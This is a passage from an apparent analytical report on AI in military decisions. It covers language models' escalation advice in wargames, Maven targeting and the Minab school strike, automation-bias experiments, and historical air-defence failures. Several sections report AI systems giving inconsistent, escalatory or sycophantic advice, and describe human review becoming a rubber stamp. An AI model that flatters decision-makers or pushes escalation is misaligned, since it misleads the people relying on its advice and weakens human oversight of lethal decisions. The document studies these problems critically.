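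Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers often changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same system the same question could receive very different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines.

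Nobody put the same scenarios to human experts, so it is unclear whether the models threatened nuclear war more often than people would. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) found that models could be more aggressive than experts in a simulated non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the results may not hold for models released later in 2026.

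### Whether people take the advice

None of these tests included a person who received the advice and then made the decision. Very few published studies measure how much risk military or political decision-makers take after getting a language model's advice in a crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) called for wargames on how decision-support AI might reshape nuclear crises, and a year later Jensen and colleagues still listed studies of people working with models as future work. The crisis games CSIS ran in 2023 varied what players knew about a rival's AI, but not the advice they received. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models' choices with those of human participants in crises including one over Taiwan, but the comparison does not show whether the models would have influenced the people.

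The closest direct evidence comes from a study of pension decisions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. Each employee then saw one of two fixed AI recommendations and could revise their decision. Eighty-one per cent revised it, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about half way. The recommendation people saw affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on the return they could expect for that risk. Adding a short explanation to the advice did not make people follow it more closely.

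If officers behaved in the same way, a commander who needed a 70 per cent chance of success, advised by a model whose threshold was 40 per cent, would lower the requirement to about 55 per cent. The commander would then order a raid with a 60 per cent chance of success, which they would otherwise have refused. But officers have more reason to resist advice than savers with imaginary money, because they have training, colleagues and responsibility for lives.

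Other experiments suggest that the influence of advice depends on the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or did not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. How much people say they trust a model is therefore a poor measure of whether it influences them.

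*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how a chatbot's advice affected 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The advice favoured what each person was already inclined to do, but on average their choices still became more alike. This is some evidence against the worry that chatbots will make bold leaders bolder and cautious ones more cautious by telling them what they want to hear. More agreement could be dangerous in a headquarters, though, since some players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames held back only because a teammate disagreed.

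Soldiers may be harder to persuade. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed algorithm aversion, meaning they rejected sound advice from a machine, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre also found signs, in realistic simulations, that people deciding whether to use lethal force do not always give weight to an AI tool's data. Both studies examined the use of force on the battlefield, not decisions to start or widen a war.

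Aversion also protects people only when they know the advice came from a machine. In the case of the Chinese ship, officers received a chatbot's conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and a commander could receive a recommendation in the same way.

Researchers could test how a language model's advice affects officers' attitudes to risk with a fairly simple experiment. They could give officers the same crisis briefing and randomly assign them a cautious model, a bold model or no adviser. To distinguish a change in risk attitude from a change in risk perception, they would need to record each officer's final decision and estimates of the odds before and after the advice.

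## How AI shrinks the human part of a strike decision

A government can take days to decide whether to start a war, but once the war has begun, its military headquarters may have to choose targets hundreds of times a day. The American armed forces now do much of that work with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. People still approve the strikes, but software does more and more of the work before that approval.

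### One launcher and two staffs

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands under trees beside a road that a drone is filming.

Without Maven, an analyst first has to watch the drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could view. An analyst who notices the launcher then has to check whether radar or intercepted calls confirm it, and that information is on other systems and sometimes on printouts in another building. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project behind Maven, said his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

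Other officers then pinpoint the launcher, check that it is a lawful target, look for civilians nearby and rank it against other targets. They also find an aircraft or a battery that can reach it in time. A commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out. Afterwards, analysts study new images to see whether the strike worked.

With Maven, software scans the video and puts a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and can see the other evidence on the same map. A second program ranks the weapons that could hit the launcher, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the system. The Pentagon's head of AI, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

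In late 2024 Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude to its software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and propose new targets. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, so another company's model may replace it.

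| Step | Staff without Maven | Staff with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Find the launcher | Analysts watch as much video as they can | Software marks objects, an analyst confirms the label |
| Gather other evidence | Analysts search separate systems | Software puts it on one map, an analyst interprets it |
| Check lawfulness and civilians | Officers and lawyers judge | Officers and lawyers judge, with more data to hand |
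| Rank it against other targets | Officers compare them | Software can propose an order |
| Choose a weapon | Officers look for one in reach | Software ranks the options, an officer picks |
| Approve the strike | A commander decides | A commander decides |
| Assess the result | Analysts study images | Software can read the reports and propose new targets |

The commander's approval is the same in both columns. The work that has moved to software is mostly judging what deserves attention. An officer can reject a yellow box around a farm lorry, but has no reason to ask about a launcher that the software missed.

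Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since its early exercises, but even at the old accuracy it could find more objects than analysts who lack time to view all the film. If 100 launchers appeared on film, software that examined all of it would identify about 60, while analysts with time for a tenth of it would identify about eight. The danger is that each object the software labels wrongly could lead to a strike on the wrong target.

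### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history.

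Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one of the exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Practice targets have no civilians living nearby, and no enemy tries to hide them. Probasco also compares the two groups' efficiency but gives no error rate for either, so we cannot tell whether the 20 people judged as well as the 2,000 had.

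Some of the work of the other 1,980 moved to the people who build and improve the software. At least 21 companies helped to build Maven, and when changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. Engineers now make some of the judgements that officers once made during a battle, because they decide beforehand what the software should recognise. Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted something close to this when they argued that armies relying on AI would become more complicated organisations.

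Army leaders hope that units with Maven will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, and each decision needed only one of them, each would have:

20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds per decision

AI targeting can move too fast to allow a second opinion. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

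### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran. According to CSIS, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. On average, that is about one target every 86 seconds. If ten reviewers had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

This is only an illustration, because the real number of reviewers is not public. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the United States was using Maven in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance.

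The 14-minute figure may also be too low, because people had examined many of the targets before the war began. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Central Command has built up its list of fixed targets over decades and that reviewers normally look over each one again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If ten reviewers had spread the first day's targets over 48 hours, they would have had about 29 minutes for each.

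The pace then slowed but stayed faster than armies were used to. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which would give the same ten reviewers 29 to 48 minutes per target. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). As the old list ran down, more of the targets were presumably new ones that nobody had studied in peacetime.

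It is hard to say how much of this was due to Maven, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the fixed ones came from the existing list. Both accounts could be true if the software drew its suggestions largely from targets that people had listed years before.

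Speed did not bring the result American leaders wanted. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In July he reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Maven can help a commander choose the next target, but whether hitting another thousand would end the war is a strategic judgement, which is easy to put off when commanders are busy choosing targets.

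### A school on an old list

The school that American forces hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. The best-documented figure is in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of whom worked at the school.

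The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard base beside it. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, says that satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound in 2013 and divided by a fence by 2016. Just Security reports that the watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls decorated in blue and pink. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the note went unseen, and the systems involved did not communicate with each other. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the school yard. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record, from which Central Command took its coordinates, still described the building as military.

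To prevent this, two databases carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab reports that the warnings also appeared in the software staff use to prepare targets. But CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers to supply targets quickly. The analysts updated the most urgent targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft that could threaten American forces. Much of the rest stayed out of date, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

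So the staff attended first to the targets most dangerous to their own side. That is understandable in the last days before a war, but it meant that the safety of civilians near less urgent targets depended on old records. The effect resembles the moral hazard that Kaag and Kreps feared from drones, although here it came from a lack of time rather than the lack of a crew on board.

AI's role in the strike remains unsettled. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list and thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search was enough to find the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting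 but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts are compatible. Software can recommend a building because someone entered it in a database years earlier and nobody removed it. Assigning responsibility would require knowing what the reviewers saw on their screens, whether that included the age of the record, and how long they looked at it. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, though an official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

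The military has since changed Maven, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, mentions dozens of changes. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff draw on more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the official databases itself, so an error may remain there even after Maven flags it. More warnings will also achieve little if commanders in a hurry bypass them, as they reportedly did in February.

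Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies what staffs do now can speed up that kind of error. He thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia from when the military first used Maven there, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased, though that alone does not prove that Maven was responsible.

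### Distance in space, time and knowledge

Physical distance from the target does not by itself make a strike decision worse, though critics of remote warfare often worry about it. A drone pilot in Nevada may have watched a house for hours and know who lives there, while a gunner ten miles away knows only its coordinates.

Distance in time is the gap between a judgement and the strike that relies on it. At Minab, the judgement that the building was military had been out of date for about ten years. Suppose that each building on a target list has a 1 per cent chance per year of passing from military to civilian use. After one year, about 10 buildings in a list of 1,000 would be wrong. After ten years without a check, the share would be:

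1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

That is about 96 buildings. The real rate of change is unknown and surely varies by place, but errors build up even if every entry was correct when an analyst made it.

Distance in knowledge is the gap between what the approving officer knows and the grounds for the recommendation. An officer who sees "naval facility" on a map may not know whether the label comes from yesterday's image or a file that is years old. Maven could widen this gap by combining many sources into one label, or narrow it by showing each source's date and origin beside the label. The people who design the screen and those who tell them what to build decide which it does. Lewis said that armed forces do not get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

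In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last seconds of the flight. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to the target the pilot has marked and steers the rest of the way without a link. A person has chosen the target, so such a drone is no more an autonomous weapon than a Tomahawk missile is. But once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian comes into view or what looked like a tank turns out to be an ambulance.

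If a drone's software may pick another vehicle after losing sight of the first, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, although it looks the same from the outside. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times in March 2026 that they leave the final decision to strike to people because they fear hitting the wrong target and the technology is still limited. One of them said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. These technical limits will become a weaker reason to keep people in the decision as the software improves.

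### Commanders who decide in advance

Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders still make the decision, but earlier and in more general terms, by setting rules about what the software may propose and the confidence level required.

The dispute over Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members, is partly about how much human judgment went into strike decisions. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that early in the war soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. Early reporting also suggested that soldiers had only seconds to consider each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that the claim about seconds was probably incorrect. They cite later reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected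 the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

Kahn and colleagues make this argument in a footnote and set the wider controversy aside, so it does little to settle what happened in Gaza. But if they are right, the most important human decision was setting the level of confidence, which commanders did for a whole class of targets at once.

Such a number contains a moral judgement. Suppose a commander counts letting a real militant go as a loss of 1 and killing an innocent person as a loss of *h*. If *p* is the chance that the person is a militant, attacking has the lower expected loss only when:

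(1 − *p*) × *h* < *p*

A commander who sets the threshold at *p* is therefore treating *h* as equal to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). At 95 per cent, killing one innocent person counts as much as letting 19 militants go. At 90 per cent, the figure is nine. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 per cent cuts the weight given to an innocent life by more than half.

Deciding by a written threshold has some advantages. The threshold applies to everyone equally, and lawyers or superiors can challenge it, whereas 20 tired officers may each apply a different standard without knowing it. This approach also resembles ordinary rules of engagement.

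But the number means what the commander thinks it means only if the software's scores are accurate. If only 70 per cent of the people scored at 90 per cent are militants, the commander has accepted an *h* of about 2.3 while believing it was nine. A score also cannot account for facts missing from the data. The school in Minab might well have passed a strict threshold, because the official record described it as military.

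Some officers want to rely much more on commanding by setting limits. Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the military should treat AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) as subordinates. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the rest to subordinates. Nichols would let agents work the same way, even when they are out of contact. He runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement to search for underpriced hardware.

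Nichols accepts that a person who takes up a post becomes answerable for it and that a machine does not, so the commander would have to take responsibility for all the risk. He also recognises that an agent's abilities are uneven. One recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can usually guess from a sergeant's record what that sergeant will find easy, but has much less evidence for judging such a model. Nichols therefore wants commanders to qualify agents on particular tasks before relying on them. That is sensible, but his own agents were buying graphics cards and their mistakes cost him money, so his lessons may not carry over to choosing whom to attack.

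The American military is already reorganising around such weapons. Around the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI, according to Keating. A single command could make it clearer who sets the limits for autonomous weapons and who is accountable for them. It could also move those decisions away from the commanders who know the ground. The effect will depend largely on whether the command only supplies and trains forces or also directs them in battle.

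### Generals who choose the bomb

New technology has also drawn senior leaders into decisions they used to leave to others. Peter Singer, who writes on military technology, calls such leaders "tactical generals" and describes a four-star general who watched live video from a Predator drone for two hours, then personally chose the size of the bomb to drop on a compound. Leaders felt this temptation before drones existed. President Lyndon Johnson reviewed bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch at the White House. Live video makes the temptation harder to resist, because a leader thousands of miles away can feel as well informed as the officer on the spot.

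Maven may strengthen this tendency. The Joint Staff in Washington and the regional commands use it, and its users share a live picture of the battlefield. Kahn and colleagues note that Central Command reportedly used it in the war with Iran to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A senior leader should look closely at a strike that might widen a war. But when senior leaders also review ordinary strikes, each decision takes longer, and junior officers who expect to be overruled may stop thinking for themselves.

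A headquarters can delegate too much and interfere too much on the same day, because its leaders' attention is limited. At the average pace of the first day in Iran, American forces would have struck about 83 other targets while Singer's general watched one compound. Leaders will tend to spend their time on the strikes they already consider important, such as the one that killed Iran's supreme leader, and leave the rest to their staff and the software.

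A target's military priority, though, is a poor guide to the political consequences of hitting it. The school in Minab was among the low-priority targets that nobody had found time to check. Five months later, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth about how it got onto a list of verified targets. A United Nations mission has since found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

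## Whether the people who approve strikes still judge them

An officer who approves recommended targets is a safeguard only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Automation bias can lead them to approve targets they should have rejected, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject sound recommendations.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40 of the wrong ones. A person has then approved every strike, but 60 of the approved targets are still wrong.

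Suppose the same reviewer also rejects 90 of the 900 sound recommendations. The reviewer then makes 150 mistakes, 60 by approving wrong targets and 90 by rejecting right ones, while approving everything would have led to 100. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to hit a wrong target than to miss a right one. If a wrong strike counts *h* times as much, the review prevents a loss of 40*h* and causes a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile when *h* is above 2.25. Most people would put *h* far higher if the wrong target might be a school.

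A reviewer who looks only at recommendations also cannot notice a launcher that the software missed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and an error of commission when they follow its bad advice.

Better software can make reviewers less careful and still leave fewer errors. Earlier research cited in Kahn and colleagues' 2026 study of West Point cadets found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and a reviewer accustomed to good advice caught just two, 18 errors would remain instead of 60.

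### Nine thousand people and an unknown aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, use such advice. Each person judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and could not see all the features clearly.

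In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. In some rounds they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in others that it was still in testing. In both cases, half of the advice was wrong.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46 per cent of those cases.

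How readily participants switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

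The curve alone does not prove this, because some switches replace a wrong answer with a right one, which is a good use of the machine. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. But few respondents were near the top of the scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was close to 0.9.

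### Cadets and their contemporaries

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured the two kinds of error using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

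| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong advice, easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice, same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The switching rates in the table come from the study's summary statistics. The study's discussion of the results gives lower rates, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

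The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often bad advice misled people, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The last row gives a better idea of the danger and also adjusts for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and practice scores. Even after that adjustment, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

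By the study's count, both groups failed to follow nearly half of the correct advice they received, but this does not show how often people rejected correct advice that contradicted them, or that algorithm aversion was the more common error. The cadets played 236 × 5 = 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of their rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The study's percentages for cadets use a base of 516, so they must cover almost every such round, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who had the right answer and then received the same answer from the AI had no reason to switch, yet the count seems to treat this as a failure to follow correct advice.

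The finding that cadets resisted bad advice is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. Horowitz and Kahn also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets took the test. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the average person's knowledge of AI changed much in that time, but accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains part of the cadets' stronger background in AI. They think military education probably helped, though they cannot prove it.

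Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent, on the lower of the two measures) as when they read that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a good sign, since people should trust a tested system more. But in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. The cadets were responding to an assurance, and a supplier's sales pitch could influence staff at a headquarters in the same way.

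### Shoot or hold fire

An experiment for the Australian Army more closely resembled a decision to kill. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to imagine that they were operating a remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying something such as a rifle or a camera, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

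Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed how often the trainees chose correctly. In one set of clips, the trainees made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and the mistake with the camera was to shoot someone harmless. Correct labels could have prevented some of these shootings, but apparently did not.

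Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also tested advice about something the trainees could see for themselves, whereas an officer using Maven may know the target only through what the software shows.

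### What a timed quiz leaves out

The people tested were cadets and trainee officers, not commanders. A colonel has more experience, but also more to lose by overruling a system that superiors favour. Nobody died because of a wrong answer in these tests, and the cadets received a bonus of only 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part. They worked alone, while many officers can ask a colleague. The time limit of seven or ten seconds was also much shorter than reviewers may have had for each target in Iran.

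Whether people form a view before or after they see the machine's advice may matter more than any of this. In the aircraft tests, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Maven draws a box around a launcher before an analyst is asked to confirm it, so the analyst may never form an independent view. This could partly explain why other researchers report far higher rates. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people in high-stakes work accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when they were demonstrably wrong.

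Participants also knew which advice came from a machine, unlike the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship. Half the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong, so the tests could not show how officers would treat a system that had been right for months, when they would have a much better reason to stop checking it. But the Israeli personnel's distrust of a replica targeting system suggests that soldiers can be sceptical even of sound advice.

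### The Vincennes

Two air-defence disasters show what real crews did under pressure. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar with other sensors, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Yet a sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own screen showed the opposite. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The captain had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was about ten miles away.

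The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a medical team's explanation for the sailor's reports. The team described "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who are convinced of one story may reject data that contradict it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, the crew of at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

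The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as algorithm aversion, or their statement that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that the Navy had never presented Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The ship's equipment had also picked up a signal, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The crew believed this misleading signal and disregarded accurate altitude data. Algorithm aversion also leads people to reject sound information from a machine, but this crew did so because they trusted one another, and there is no sign that they distrusted Aegis.

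Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe also wanted a better display, because the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude as it changed.

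### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews made the opposite error with Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, describes both shootdowns in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In the first, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew let the system fire on it. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired.

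That precaution failed in the second incident. Interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Intending only to prepare, an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the false target but found and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen.

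The Tornado case fits automation bias well. In the F-18 case, the officer did not know, or forgot, what his own order would make the machine do; he had not accepted a recommendation to fire. Hawley concludes that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew lacks adequate training, regardless of the rules on human control.

The crews had some reason to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and probably stopped every one. But the Army had trained the operators to trust the software, and they used it while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones. A perfect record against missiles would then be little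 help in judging whether the next alarm was genuine. The Board also blamed weak links between air-defence systems and the poor performance of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, so human trust was only part of the cause.

The shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. After the second, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) notes that the order effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Within weeks, the American military had gone from trusting the system too much to hardly using it. A ballistic missile can arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, but fortunately Iraq fired no more of them.

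Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the two services taught their crews opposite habits. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy taught sailors that their equipment might be wrong and left more decisions to them. Training evidently influences which error is more likely, but neither approach prevented a disaster.

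### When a machine acts for someone

Even people who understand the facts may behave worse when a machine carries out the act. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people ease their guilt by sharing responsibility with a machine and so take less care.

Experiments on cheating offer some evidence. In the first study of Köbis and colleagues' *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), 597 people each watched ten rolls of a die in private. They earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them. The researchers varied how people gave these instructions. One version required a rule for every possible roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to state the lie explicitly. The researchers concluded that delegating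 to AI can make people more dishonest.

A commander who sets a confidence threshold for targeting software is in a similar position to those who delegated, because the commander gives an instruction in advance and never has to order the death of a particular innocent person. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer found that Americans blame a drone's operator less as the drone becomes more autonomous, so such commanders have some reason to expect leniency too.

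But the people in the die experiment cheated for a few cents, and nobody else saw the rolls. Military orders leave records, and courts can punish people who give unlawful ones. Soldiers rarely profit from hitting the wrong target, although they may gain speed or safety by checking less. The die task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport, but killing is far more serious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delegation can weaken a moral restraint, but it does not measure how much this would happen in war.

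The trainees in the Australian study always fired the gun themselves, so the study does not settle the question. A better test would have some officers decide whether to take each simulated shot and others write the rules for a machine that shoots for them. Researchers could then compare how much danger to civilians each group accepted.

### Judgement without practice

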